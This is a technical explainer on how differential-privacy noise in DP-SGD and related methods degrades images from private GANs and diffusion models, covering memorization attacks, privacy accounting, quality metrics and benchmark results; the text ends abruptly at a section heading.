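# How privacy noise degrades the images made by differentially private generative models

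## How privacy noise enters an image generator

A generative image model is a neural network that learns from a collection of pictures to produce new ones of the same general kind. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any single input record can affect a computation's result. Researchers have combined the two since at least 2018 so that, for example, a hospital could publish synthetic scans without exposing the patients whose scans were used in training. The guarantee comes from random noise, which developers usually add during training. Noise that hides one patient's scan also disturbs what the network learns from all the others, so the images tend to get worse as the guarantee gets stronger.

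### Why generators need a guarantee

Without privacy noise, some of the images a generator produces are near-copies of its training images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the training set of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, and generated 500 pictures from each. When at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical to one another, they suspected that the model had memorized a training image. They confirmed 94 such images by pixel distance, and checking by eye raised the total to 109. Most were photographs of a recognizable person.

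That is a small number for 175 million generated pictures, and the copied images each appeared many times in the training set. Models trained on smaller collections reproduce a larger share of them. The same team trained sixteen models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10 (50,000 thumbnail photographs in ten classes), and found 1,280 distinct training images among about a million samples. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained models on sets of 242 to 10,000 medical scans. On average, the models reproduced 37.2% of the training scans, and 68.7% of the synthetic scans were copies of a patient's data. These figures include flipped, rotated or slightly altered copies, which are still a privacy concern.

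Informal remedies, such as removing duplicate training images, help only somewhat. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained, the number of extracted images fell from 1,280 to 986. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, still recovered training images from newer systems, including ones whose developers had removed duplicates. A failed attack is also weak evidence that a model is private, because attacks improve. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, needed neither captions nor access to the training data. They partly corrupted an image, let Stable Diffusion v1.4 restore it, and repeated this thousands of times until the picture settled on something the model had memorized.

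Average measures of privacy can also mislead. Imperial College London, describing a study of medical imaging models led by Moritz Knolle, reports that standard privacy tests can miss serious risks to individual patients, especially those from groups underrepresented in the data. A privacy guarantee therefore needs to limit the risk to every record, even from attacks that are not yet known.

### The definition

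Cynthia Dwork and colleagues set out such a bound in 2006. Let M be the whole training procedure, which takes a dataset and returns a trained network. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the randomness of training. S can be any set of networks, such as all those that would reproduce one particular woman's photograph. If training without her photograph yields such a network with probability p, training with it yields one with probability at most e^ε·p + δ. The privacy parameter ε, or privacy budget, sets the size of the permitted difference, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The factor e^ε is about 1.22 at ε = 0.2, 2.72 at ε = 1, and roughly 22,000 at ε = 10, which sounds like very little protection if read literally.

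Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, describe the second parameter, δ, as the probability with which the plain ε guarantee may break. They prefer a value below 1/N, where N is the number of training records. The reason is that a program could publish each record outright with probability δ and still satisfy the inequality, even at ε = 0. With δ = 1/N, it would publish one record on average. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DPImageBench*, a benchmark of twelve private image-synthesis methods, use a smaller value, 1/N divided by the logarithm of N.

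"Neighbouring" has two common meanings. Under add-or-remove-one, D′ is D with one image added or removed. Under replace-one, D′ is D with one image replaced by another. Eight of the twelve methods in the benchmark use add-or-remove-one, three use replace-one and one uses both. The choice matters when comparing privacy guarantees, because the same amount of noise gives a weaker guarantee under replace-one. Replacing an image removes one contribution to a sum and adds another, so it can change the sum twice as much as adding or removing a single image.

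In both versions the record is normally one image, not necessarily one person. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, stresses the importance of identifying this unit of protection. If a patient contributes k scans and δ is zero, a guarantee of ε per scan gives the patient only a weaker guarantee of kε.

It follows from the definition of differential privacy that anything computed from a private result, without going back to the data, stays equally private. This is called the post-processing rule. Once a generator's weights satisfy (ε, δ)-DP, its owner can draw any number of images from it, and can change the sampling procedure to get better-looking ones, at the same ε. In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models*, Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2022) count this as an advantage over training a private classifier for each task, since one private generator can supply data for all of them.

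The rule stops applying as soon as anyone looks at the private data again, which is easy to do by accident. Gong and colleagues found several earlier evaluations in which researchers picked the best classifier by its accuracy on the sensitive test images, which violates DP. Dockhorn and colleagues did not use the true standard deviation of their training pixels as a setting, because revealing it would have caused some privacy loss. They used the standard deviation of a uniform distribution between −1 and 1 instead. However, they left the privacy loss from tuning their other settings out of the total, as is customary in the field, reasoning that it is small.

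### One step of private training

Networks normally learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient of the error, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues put into the form now in general use, changes the step as follows:

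1. Draw a batch by including each of the N training images independently with probability q = B/N, so that B is the expected batch size.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each image in the batch. If g is longer than the clipping norm C, scale it down to length C, and otherwise leave it alone.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
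5. Divide by B and move the weights against the result, by an amount that the learning rate η sets.

In one line, with θ for the weights and z for a vector of independent standard normal numbers,

θ ← θ − (η/B) · ( Σ g·min(1, C/‖g‖) + σC·z ).

Clipping caps the length of each image's gradient at C, so adding or removing an image changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. Noise with standard deviation σC then hides that change to a degree that depends only on σ. Without the cap, no finite amount of noise would be sure to hide an unusual image, because nobody knows in advance how long its gradient might be.

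Abadi and colleagues add noise at every training step, rejecting the simpler plan of training normally and adding noise once to the finished weights. Because there is generally no tight description of how the final weights depend on any one example, noise added at the end would have to cover the worst case, which would make the model useless. Adding noise at every step also gives a privacy guarantee that holds against an adversary who knows the training procedure and has the weights.

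### From σ to ε and back

Each step reveals a little about the training data, and training takes thousands of steps. A privacy accountant is a calculation that turns σ, the batch size and the number of steps into a total ε for a chosen δ. It uses the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the observed result's probability with a given image in the data to its probability without that image. The loss is random because it depends on the noise the program drew.

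Older composition theorems summarized each step as a single pair (ε, δ) and combined the pairs, which overstated the total privacy loss. The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues keeps more information about the distribution of the loss. It bounds the logarithms of the moments at each step, adds these bounds across steps, and converts the sum to ε only at the end. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier theorem gave ε = 9.34 after 10,000 steps, and the moments accountant gave 1.26. After 40,000 steps, the figures were 24.22 and 2.55.

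The ε values of 9.34 and 1.26 describe the same training. A reported ε is a proven upper bound, and a better proof lowers it without changing the images. More recent accountants have continued to tighten the bound. Dockhorn and colleagues used one based on Rényi differential privacy, a related measure that is easy to add up over training steps, and *Beyond Membership* (2025) describes the spread of numerical accountants with even tighter bounds. An ε from an old paper may therefore be larger than the one the same training run would receive today.

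In Abadi and colleagues' figures, quadrupling the number of steps roughly doubled the total ε. This agrees with their main theorem, under which, for small ε, σ is large enough if it is at least a constant times q·√(T·log(1/δ))/ε, where T is the number of steps.

Developers usually run the accountant backwards. They fix ε and δ, decide on a batch size and a number of steps, and look for the smallest σ that stays within the budget. Dockhorn and colleagues did this for MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 small training images of handwritten digits. In every run they used a batch size of 4,096, 300 passes through the data (about 4,400 steps), C = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Only the target ε changed:

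| Target ε | Noise multiplier σ | Noise per weight after dividing by B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.49 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 18.28 | 0.0045 |
| 0.2 | 82.5 | 0.020 |

Making ε fifty times smaller required about 33 times as much noise. The signal in the gradients doesn't get stronger to compensate, because clipping limits each image's gradient to the same maximum length in all three rows.

The amount of data also affects how much noise is needed. On CelebA, a larger collection of celebrity faces, the same team needed a σ of only 1.30 at ε = 10 and 8.83 at ε = 1, even though they set δ ten times smaller. With more images and a batch size of 2,048, each face was less likely to be used in any given training step, so hiding it took less noise.

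### Why "noise level" is a treacherous phrase

With everything else fixed, more noise (a larger σ) gives a smaller ε, but papers often use one word for both. Abadi and colleagues call σ the noise level in their text, but their CIFAR-10 figure compares "different noise levels" that are values of ε (2, 4 and 8), with σ equal to 6 throughout. *RDP-GAN* (2020) labels its sample images by "noise scale" but lists values of ε. It also describes some digits as hard to recognize at ε = 5, although its other setting, ε = 0.5, is more private by the standard definition. *PPGAN* (2019) describes its images as getting worse "as the privacy budget increases", but the ε values beside them fall from infinity to 20, 10 and 5.

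Converting between σ and ε requires knowing the other settings, such as the batch size and number of steps. *Private GANs, Revisited* (2023) includes experiments in which the number of steps is calculated from the batch size, σ and a fixed ε of 10. Across those runs, σ varies nearly tenfold, from 0.6 to 5.6, but ε is the same at the end of each. A larger σ makes each step noisier but uses less of the privacy budget, so training can run for more steps. "High noise" can therefore mean either a strict privacy guarantee or just a long training run with noisy steps.

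### Three kinds of generator and where the noise goes

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a random vector into an image in a single pass. The discriminator receives real and generated images and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. Only the discriminator receives the private images, so DP-GAN applies DP-SGD only to the discriminator, and the privacy guarantee extends to the generator through post-processing. GS-WGAN, another method in the benchmark by Gong and colleagues, instead adds noise to the gradient that the discriminator passes back to the generator.

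A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, the program mixes a random amount of Gaussian noise into an image, and the network tries to predict what was added. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The network learns directly from the private images, so DP-SGD has to be applied to all of its training on them. This direct learning also makes unprotected diffusion models prone to leaking training images. Nasr and colleagues tested two ready-made CIFAR-10 models with the same image-quality score and recovered 301 training images from the diffusion model and 150 from the GAN.

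The noise that a diffusion model removes has nothing to do with privacy, though papers commonly write σ for both its level and the privacy multiplier. The diffusion noise level describes how corrupted a training picture is, and in the experiments of Dockhorn and colleagues it runs from 0.002 to 80. The privacy multiplier, which reaches a similar value of 82.5 in the table above, describes how much the program disturbs the gradients.

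A latent diffusion model does the same thing on compressed images. An autoencoder, a network that has already been trained, shrinks each image to a short code and expands codes back into images, and the diffusion process works only on the codes. Stable Diffusion is one example. Developers can train such a model on public images first and then adapt it to the private ones. In DP-LDM, for instance, they adjust only selected parts of the network on the private images, so the noise disturbs fewer weights.

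Gradients are the most common place for the noise, but Gong and colleagues sort methods by three possible locations:

- At the input, DP-MERF condenses the sensitive images into a numerical summary of their features, adds noise to that summary, and trains a generator to match it.
- Inside training, seven of the twelve methods add noise to the weight gradients. GS-WGAN adds it to the gradient that reaches the generator, and DP-Kernel to the training loss, the number that measures the generator's error.
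- At the output, Private Evolution never trains on the private images. Each of them votes for the most similar picture among candidates from an existing generator, and the noise goes into the vote counts, which then decide which candidates the generator should vary further.

DP-FETA, one of the seven, combines the approaches by first training a diffusion model on noisy average images and then continuing with DP-SGD on the original images.

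### Obscuring a single photograph is a different task

People also add noise directly to photographs, for example to hide a bystander's face. Croft, Sack and Shi (2021) explicitly distinguish this from private machine learning in *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy*. Someone who obscures a photograph wants to publish it with as much preserved as possible, apart from the identity. A private generator produces new images rather than versions of anyone's photograph, and these only have to look as though they could have come from the same collection as the training photographs.

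Blurring and pixelization, the familiar ways to obscure an image, carry no formal privacy guarantee, and a neural network trained on labelled examples of pixelized faces can learn to identify the people in them. Differential privacy can provide a guarantee for a single image, but the noise must then be large enough to hide that image's content on its own. Croft and colleagues note that adding enough pixel noise for strong privacy leaves an image unrecognizable as a human face. DP-SGD instead adds noise to a sum of gradients over thousands of images, and this noise reaches the output only through the network's weights. It damages the network's learned ability to generate images and so affects every image the network later produces.

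## What damaged samples look like and how their quality is measured

Privacy noise can make a generator's images blurry, which is the best-known fault, but it can also make them grainy, misshapen or wrongly coloured. The images may all look alike, or they may be well made but show the wrong thing. The usual quality scores react differently to these faults, so a reported loss of quality means little unless the reader knows which score was used.

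### What goes wrong in the pictures

Reports of blur date back to at least 2018, when Xie, Lin and colleagues trained a GAN on handwritten digits at four values of ε for *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network*. They printed the samples beside the most similar training images and concluded from the pictures that more noise gave blurrier digits.

In *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions*, Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of generator on only 100 digit images, ten per digit. They added noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.4 to the clipped gradients. They estimated privacy leakage by experiment rather than with a privacy accountant, so these settings cannot be matched to the ε values in other papers. The samples still show several faults side by side.

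The first model to fail was a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into short codes and to turn random codes into new images. At 0.1 its digits were blurry and looked much alike. At 0.4 it could no longer reproduce the digits it had trained on. Strokes were missing or misshapen, and the digits were hard to identify. The diffusion model's samples kept some of their shape at 0.2, and the GAN's still did at 0.4. All three models also got worse at drawing the digit they were asked for, so even a clear image of a 7 counts as damaged if the request was for a 1.

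Grain is more typical of methods that add noise to the images themselves. *Training generative models from privatized data* (2023) adds noise to each image before training a GAN on the noisy copies. The GAN produced readable digits at ε = 25 and 30, but smaller values left "a lot of noise in the generated samples" or eroded the digits.

Photographs have more detail to lose. Bayrooti, Esteves and colleagues (2026) report in *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling* that private fine-tuning often damages fine textures most. Colours can also shift, as an experiment in the section on fine detail illustrates.

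Mode collapse, in which the samples are nearly identical, is harder to attribute to privacy noise alone, because GANs also collapse without it. In the 100-digit experiment, the GAN collapsed badly when trained without noise, but with a little noise its samples spread over the whole range of digits. Arroyo Galende and colleagues think the noise kept the discriminator from memorizing its few examples. This benefit would be much smaller with a training set of ordinary size.

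The last kind of damage shows only when the samples are compared with the real images. Private Evolution, which uses private images to vote on candidates from an existing generator, can return varied and realistic pictures that have little to do with the private collection.

### One number for every fault

Most papers on private generators report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. Inception is a network trained to classify the everyday photographs of ImageNet, a large public collection. To compute FID, one feeds it the real and the generated images and records its internal description of each, a long list of numbers called features. With μ for the average of the features, Σ for their covariance matrix, and the subscripts r and g for real and generated images,

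FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2} ).

The first term grows when the average features of the generated images differ from those of the real ones. The second grows when the features differ in their spread or in how they vary together. A lower score is better, and zero means the two sets match in both respects.

With a single feature, the FID formula reduces to (m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)², where m is the mean, s is the standard deviation, and r and g denote real and generated images. A generator scores 9 if its mean is off by 3 and its standard deviation is correct, but also if its mean is correct and its standard deviation is 3 too small. FID therefore does not show whether images are blurred or repetitive. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) made this objection to single-number scores in general, and *CADMA* (2026) repeats it for FID and a newer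 alternative.

FID has other weaknesses that matter for private generators:

- It takes no account of labels. If a model draws good digits but mixes up which is which, its FID need not change.
- It barely penalizes copying, as Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023) point out in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*. A generator that simply returned its training images would get an excellent score, although this is the very thing that differential privacy is meant to prevent.
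- It needs many images. *SoK* (2025), a survey of synthetic image generation, leaves FID out because its datasets are too small for a stable estimate.
- Its features come from ImageNet. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) summarizes evidence that FID can mislead on collections unlike ImageNet, such as faces. Medical scans are further away still.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared 17 measures with human judgments and found that FID underrated the realism of images from diffusion models. They got better results with features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. If the same bias holds under privacy noise, comparing private diffusion models with private GANs by FID is somewhat unfair to the diffusion models.

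### Twelve methods under the same conditions

DPImageBench, the benchmark by Gong and colleagues, shows how much the choice of measure matters. They ran twelve methods on seven datasets that they treated as sensitive: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA, FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes), EuroSAT (satellite images) and Camelyon (microscope images of lymph-node tissue).

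The study used ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes, as public data. Most of the generators had about 3.8 million adjustable weights, and each method produced 60,000 images per dataset for scoring. For the main comparison, the study reduced larger images to 32×32 pixels. It also changed network designs and other settings to make the comparison fair, so its numbers can differ from those in the original papers.

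The table below gives some of their results at ε = 10. Accuracy here is downstream accuracy, the share of real test images that a classifier labels correctly after training only on generated ones.

| Method and dataset | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-GAN, CIFAR-10 | 138.7 | 2.65 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 30.5% |
| PrivImage, CIFAR-10 | 13.1 | 8.41 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 78.4% |
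| DP-LoRA, MNIST | 95.4 | 1.85 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 97.1% |
| Private Evolution, MNIST | 45.3 | 2.79 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 32.7% |
| PrivImage, MNIST | 2.3 | 2.16 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 97.8% |
| Private Evolution, Camelyon | 69.1 | 4.58 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 64.9% |

PrivImage is a diffusion model that first trains on public images chosen to resemble the private ones. DP-LoRA adapts a latent diffusion model by training only a small set of added weights.

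### Realism and variety

Precision and recall separately measure image quality and variety, which FID combines into one score. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) defines precision as the probability that a random generated image falls within the range of the real ones, and recall as the probability that a random real image falls within the range of the generated ones. In practice, Gong and colleagues find each image's nearest neighbour in the other set, again using Inception features, and check whether it is close enough.

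On CIFAR-10, 67% of DP-GAN's images were close to a real photograph, the highest precision of any method, but only 1% of the real photographs had a generated image close to them. DP-GAN's images resembled only a small part of the dataset, and its FID of 138.7 reflects this. PrivImage had a lower precision of 56%, but its images covered far more of the real photographs, and its FID was about a tenth as large.

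The same thing happened with diffusion models. DPDM, which trains one from scratch under DP-SGD, reached a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.04 on CIFAR-10. PDP-Diffusion, which differs mainly in starting from public images, had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.66. On these photographs, most of the difference between DPDM's FID of 110.1 and PDP-Diffusion's 18.4 seems to come from missing variety rather than blur.

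High precision doesn't prove that the images are good either. Precision measures only how many generated images lie near a real one in Inception's feature space, and a vague image might meet that criterion.

Private Evolution showed the opposite pattern on Camelyon, with a precision of 0.01 and a recall of 0.77. Its starting generator had been trained only on ImageNet. The generated images were varied enough for most of the real tissue samples to count as covered, but hardly any of the generated images fell within the range of real tissue. The low precision reflects the drift described above.

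The Inception Score misses it completely. It uses the classifier's verdict on each generated image, p(y|x), and the average verdict over all of them, p(y):

IS = exp( average over images x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is high when Inception is confident about each image and the images fall into many different classes. The private images appear nowhere in the formula.

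Private Evolution had the highest Inception Score on six of the seven datasets. On MNIST it scored 2.79 to PrivImage's 2.16, but a classifier trained on its digits recognized only 32.7% of real ones, compared with 97.8% for PrivImage. Gong and colleagues say the score makes sense only for natural images, since Inception has no classes for digits or tissue. This is a reason for caution about older results that rely on the score. In *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images*, for example, Schwabedal, Michel and Riontino (2020) used it to conclude that beyond some point a larger privacy budget adds little to the quality of generated digits.

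### Copying and human preference

Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) was designed to penalize copying of training images that other measures miss. It estimates a probability density from the features of the generated images and combines their realism, their variety and their difference from the training images into one score, where lower is better. Because it is a single score, it does not show which of the three is at fault. Gong and colleagues found that methods with a good FLD usually did well on most other measures too, but the rankings can differ. On Camelyon, DP-LoRA had a slightly better FLD than PrivImage (−5.09 against −4.76), although its FID was more than three times as high (36.8 against 10.1).

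ImageReward is a model trained to predict which picture people would prefer. Its developers used 136,892 comparisons in which people ranked images made from the same text prompt (*ImageReward*, 2023). The private datasets have no prompts, so Gong and colleagues wrote simple ones from the class labels, such as "An image of a" followed by the class name.

The scoring model was poorly suited to these images. Every method got a negative average score on every dataset, which the team attributes to the images' small size, since the model was built for 1024×1024 pictures. On CIFAR-10, GS-WGAN and DP-LoRA got similar scores, −2.28 and −2.18, despite FIDs of 194.4 and 27.8. On CelebA, DP-GAN scored higher than PDP-Diffusion, −0.69 to −1.09, despite a recall of 0.05 and nearly four times the FID. None of these scores are direct human ratings of private samples.

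### Usefulness for training a classifier

Downstream accuracy is the most practical of these measures, because training other models is a common reason for publishing synthetic images. It also detects wrong labels, which FID does not. But a classifier can learn from unrealistic images. A classifier trained on the DP-LoRA digits in the table reached 97.1% accuracy, even though the digits had an FID of 95.4 and a precision of zero.

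Gong and colleagues suggest that such images keep the shapes that distinguish the classes but lose realistic texture and detail. But image size seems to explain much of the gap. MNIST digits measure 28×28 pixels, and when the team resized them to 32×32, as in the original DP-LoRA work, DP-LoRA's FID fell to 12.1. The FID of DP-LDM, a similar method, fell from 99.1 to 13.4. The privacy budget was the same in both cases. FID is known to be sensitive to such details. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) shows that the method used to shrink images can change which model scores best. Comparing FIDs from different papers therefore requires checking the image sizes.

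As noise increases, one measure can also worsen while the other improves. In the 100-digit experiment, the GAN's FID worsened from 50 to 62 when the noise went from 0 to 0.1, while downstream accuracy improved from about 40% to 50%. With diffusion models, even changing the sampling procedure after training can improve one measure and worsen the other.

Accuracy figures also depend on which snapshot of the classifier evaluators choose from those produced during training. For five of the twelve methods, the published evaluations chose the snapshot that did best on the real test images. This breaks the privacy guarantee and inflates the result, because the same images are used both to choose the classifier and to test it. For three other methods, training stopped after a fixed number of passes, which is private but may be too early or too late. For two, the evaluations used synthetic images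 to choose, which is also private, but the best classifier for synthetic images may not be the best for real ones.

DPImageBench instead sets aside some real images that it uses for neither training nor testing. For each snapshot, the program counts the correct answers on these images and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. It keeps the snapshot with the highest noisy count. Since the generator never trained on these images, the total privacy loss is the larger of the losses from training the generator and selecting the snapshot, rather than their sum. DPImageBench sets the two losses equal, so the selection does not increase the total.

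Averaged over the seven datasets, the correction lowered accuracy by 1.33 percentage points at ε = 1 and by 1.12 at ε = 10. Selecting with synthetic images lowered it by 4.48 and 3.00 points. Some individual results fell much further. DP-Kernel on EuroSAT, for example, lost 21.2 and 24.9 points when synthetic images were used for selection, but none with the noisy real images. The original reports were therefore too optimistic, though usually not by much, and selecting with synthetic images can make a method look far worse than it is.

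### Blur is rarely measured

A common direct measure of sharpness is the variance of the Laplacian. The Laplacian at each pixel is four times its brightness minus the total brightness of its four neighbours. It is large at a crisp edge and close to zero where brightness changes smoothly, so a blurred image has a low variance. Grain also produces large differences between neighbouring pixels, so it can easily be mistaken for sharpness. It would make sense to compare the variance of real and generated images and also check for grain.

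Papers on private generators don't normally do this. Gong and colleagues list the measures used in the original papers on their twelve methods and one other, which are only FID, the Inception Score and classifier accuracy. Statements about blur are generally based on a rise in FID or on looking at samples. For example, *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) shows CIFAR-10 images generated at ε = 8, 4, 2 and 1 beside real ones and notes a visible loss of fidelity. Such grids are useful evidence, but they show few images and don't measure how much sharper one setting's images are than another's.

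Some older image measures are misleading for this purpose. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares images pixel by pixel, and a higher score is meant to indicate a better image. In the 100-digit experiment, the variational autoencoder's PSNR rose from 9.89 to 11.00 as its digits became blurrier, while its FID worsened from 28 to 169. This happens because PSNR depends on squared errors. A crisp stroke in slightly the wrong place counts as an error twice, once where the ink is and once where it should have been, while a grey smear across both places produces a smaller total error.

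## How gradient noise competes with the training signal

Each step of DP-SGD adds noise to a sum of gradients, and how much the network learns depends partly on how large the sum is relative to the noise. A short calculation gives an upper limit on this ratio, which explains why developers of private generators use much larger batches than usual and often much smaller networks.

### The ratio in a single step

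Let d be the number of weights that training adjusts, which papers usually call parameters. No clipped gradient is longer than C, so the sum of B of them has length at most BC. The noise has d independent entries, each with standard deviation σC. Its expected squared length is σ²C²d, so its length is about σC√d. Dividing the first length by the second gives

signal-to-noise ratio ≤ BC / (σC√d) = B / (σ√d).

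The clipping norm cancels out. Doubling the batch doubles the limit, and a network with four times as many weights halves it.

Dockhorn and colleagues trained a network with 1.75 million weights on MNIST. At σ = 1 and a batch size of 64, which is common in ordinary training, the upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.05, so the noise is at least twenty times as long as the signal. With their actual batch size of 4,096, the limit is 3.1. In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*, Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (2023) adapted a network of about 80 million weights to tissue images with batches of 16,384, for which the limit at σ = 1 is 1.8.

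The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, so going from 1.75 to 80 million weights makes it about 7 times longer. Some papers misstate this. Dockhorn and colleagues write that the length grows linearly, which would make it 46 times longer, but it is the squared length that grows linearly. The noise on any single weight stays the same, while the signal on each weight gets weaker because a gradient of length C is spread over more weights.

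In practice σ is rarely exactly 1. The next table gives the limits for the σ values that Dockhorn and colleagues used. Their CelebA network had 1.80 million weights.

| Dataset | Batch size | ε | σ | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,096 | 10 | 2.49 | 1.2 |
| MNIST | 4,096 | 1 | 18.28 | 0.17 |
| MNIST | 4,096 | 0.2 | 82.5 | 0.04 |
| CelebA | 2,048 | 10 | 1.30 | 1.2 |
| CelebA | 2,048 | 1 | 8.83 | 0.17 |

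At ε = 1, the noise in every step was at least six times as long as the signal, but a classifier trained on the resulting digits still recognized 95.3% of real ones. The signal-to-noise ratio is also a poor way to rank different models. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained a larger MNIST network, with 4.2 million weights, at ε = 10 and σ = 2.852. Its ratio was at most 0.7, but their classifier reached 98.6%, compared with 98.1% for Dockhorn and colleagues. The two teams used different classifiers, so this small difference doesn't show that the larger generator was better, but it did produce useful digits despite its lower ratio. Quality also doesn't always decline smoothly as noise increases. In one GAN, described in the next section, it drops abruptly near σ = 0.9.

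### Learning from steps that are mostly noise

The true ratio is usually well below the limit, because gradients from different images partly cancel. If 4,096 gradients of length C pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would have a length of about 64C, since 64 is the square root of 4,096. At σ = 1, the ratio for the MNIST network would then be 0.05 instead of 3.1.

Over many steps, however, some of the noise also cancels, because the program draws it afresh each time. After T steps, the accumulated noise is only about √T times as long as the noise of one step, while a signal that always pointed the same way would be T times as long. The signal-to-noise ratio for a whole run can be up to √T times the ratio for one step. Over the roughly 4,400 steps of the MNIST runs, the limits on this ratio rise from 1.2, 0.17 and 0.04 to about 82, 11 and 2.5. The real figures are lower because the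 gradient changes direction as the network learns. Dockhorn and colleagues also keep a running average of the weights, which smooths out some of the noise from recent steps.

A lower learning rate helps as well, although it shrinks signal and noise equally. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, prove that, for a smooth loss and a small enough learning rate η, one step lowers the expected loss by at least

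(η/2) · ( ‖g‖² − MSE ),

where g is the true gradient and MSE is the expected squared error of the private one. If noise were the only error, this would guarantee progress only at a ratio above one. But the bound also covers errors that always push the same way, and random noise does less harm than that. The progress from a step shrinks in proportion to η, while the expected damage from random noise shrinks with η². A network can therefore improve at ratios far below one if it takes small steps. It then needs more of them, and every step uses up some of the privacy budget.

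The noise also has less effect than its length suggests. It spreads evenly over all the directions in which the weights can move, while useful gradients may lie in only a few of them. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, analyse this for a single layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. They measure a change to the matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the change can stretch any input.

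In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, noise of standard deviation s on each weight has a length of 1,000s. By random matrix theory, however, its spectral norm is only about (√1,000 + √1,000)s, or 63s. One image's gradient for such a layer acts along a single direction, so its length and spectral norm are equal. Relative to the gradient, the noise is therefore about sixteen times weaker when measured by spectral norm than by length.

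Noise still harms wider layers more, but the harm grows more slowly with width. When Wang and colleagues trained simple networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, the usual rule for transferring a learning rate from a narrow network to a wide one failed once they added noise. They correct for this by also matching the ratio of noise to signal in every layer. They tested classifiers and language models rather than image generators, but the argument about matrices doesn't depend on what the network produces.

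### Steps and batch size at a fixed ε

When ε is fixed, changing the batch size or the number of steps also changes σ. Under the theorem of Abadi and colleagues given earlier, the σ that a run needs is roughly proportional to q√T/ε when ε is small. Since q = B/N, dividing σ by B gives the noise on each weight after averaging over the batch, in units of C:

σ/B ∝ √T / (Nε).

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) call σ/B the noise-batch ratio and consider it a better guide to learning than σ alone. According to the formula, halving the number of private images does about as much harm as halving ε, and doubling the number of steps makes each step about 40% noisier.

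The batch size does not appear in the formula because a bigger batch averages over more images, but each image is also more likely to be in it, so hiding that image takes proportionally more noise. Large batches still help because the formula fails for small ones. Once σ is down to about one, reducing it further makes the privacy loss rise steeply, so a smaller batch has nearly the same noise and less signal.

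Enlarging the batch therefore helps only up to a point. McKenna and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that puts this point at roughly N√(ε/T). For MNIST and 4,400 steps, that is about 900 images at ε = 1 and 2,900 at ε = 10, so the batches of 4,096 exceeded both values.

A smaller ε can be reached by adding more noise per step, as Dockhorn and colleagues did on MNIST, or by taking fewer steps. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues reduced the number of steps in proportion to ε on CIFAR-10. Under the formula, reducing ε tenfold this way requires about three times as much noise per step, instead of ten times.

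Computing time can also limit training to a fixed number of passes through the data, E. A larger batch then means fewer steps, because T = EN/B, and the total noise over the run, σ√T, is proportional to E/ε and no longer depends on the batch size. When Rehn and colleagues adapted pretrained image classifiers to private data in eight passes, they found that at small ε the total noise hardly changed over a wide range of batch sizes. Smaller batches therefore allowed more steps with little extra noise, and moderate batches could do better than the largest. On CIFAR-100, training needed at least about 20 steps to work well.

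A moderate batch in private training is still large by ordinary standards. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) compares optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, while holding the amount of data processed constant. In its experiments, the best batch size with privacy was 15 to 300 times the best size without it.

### What clipping distorts

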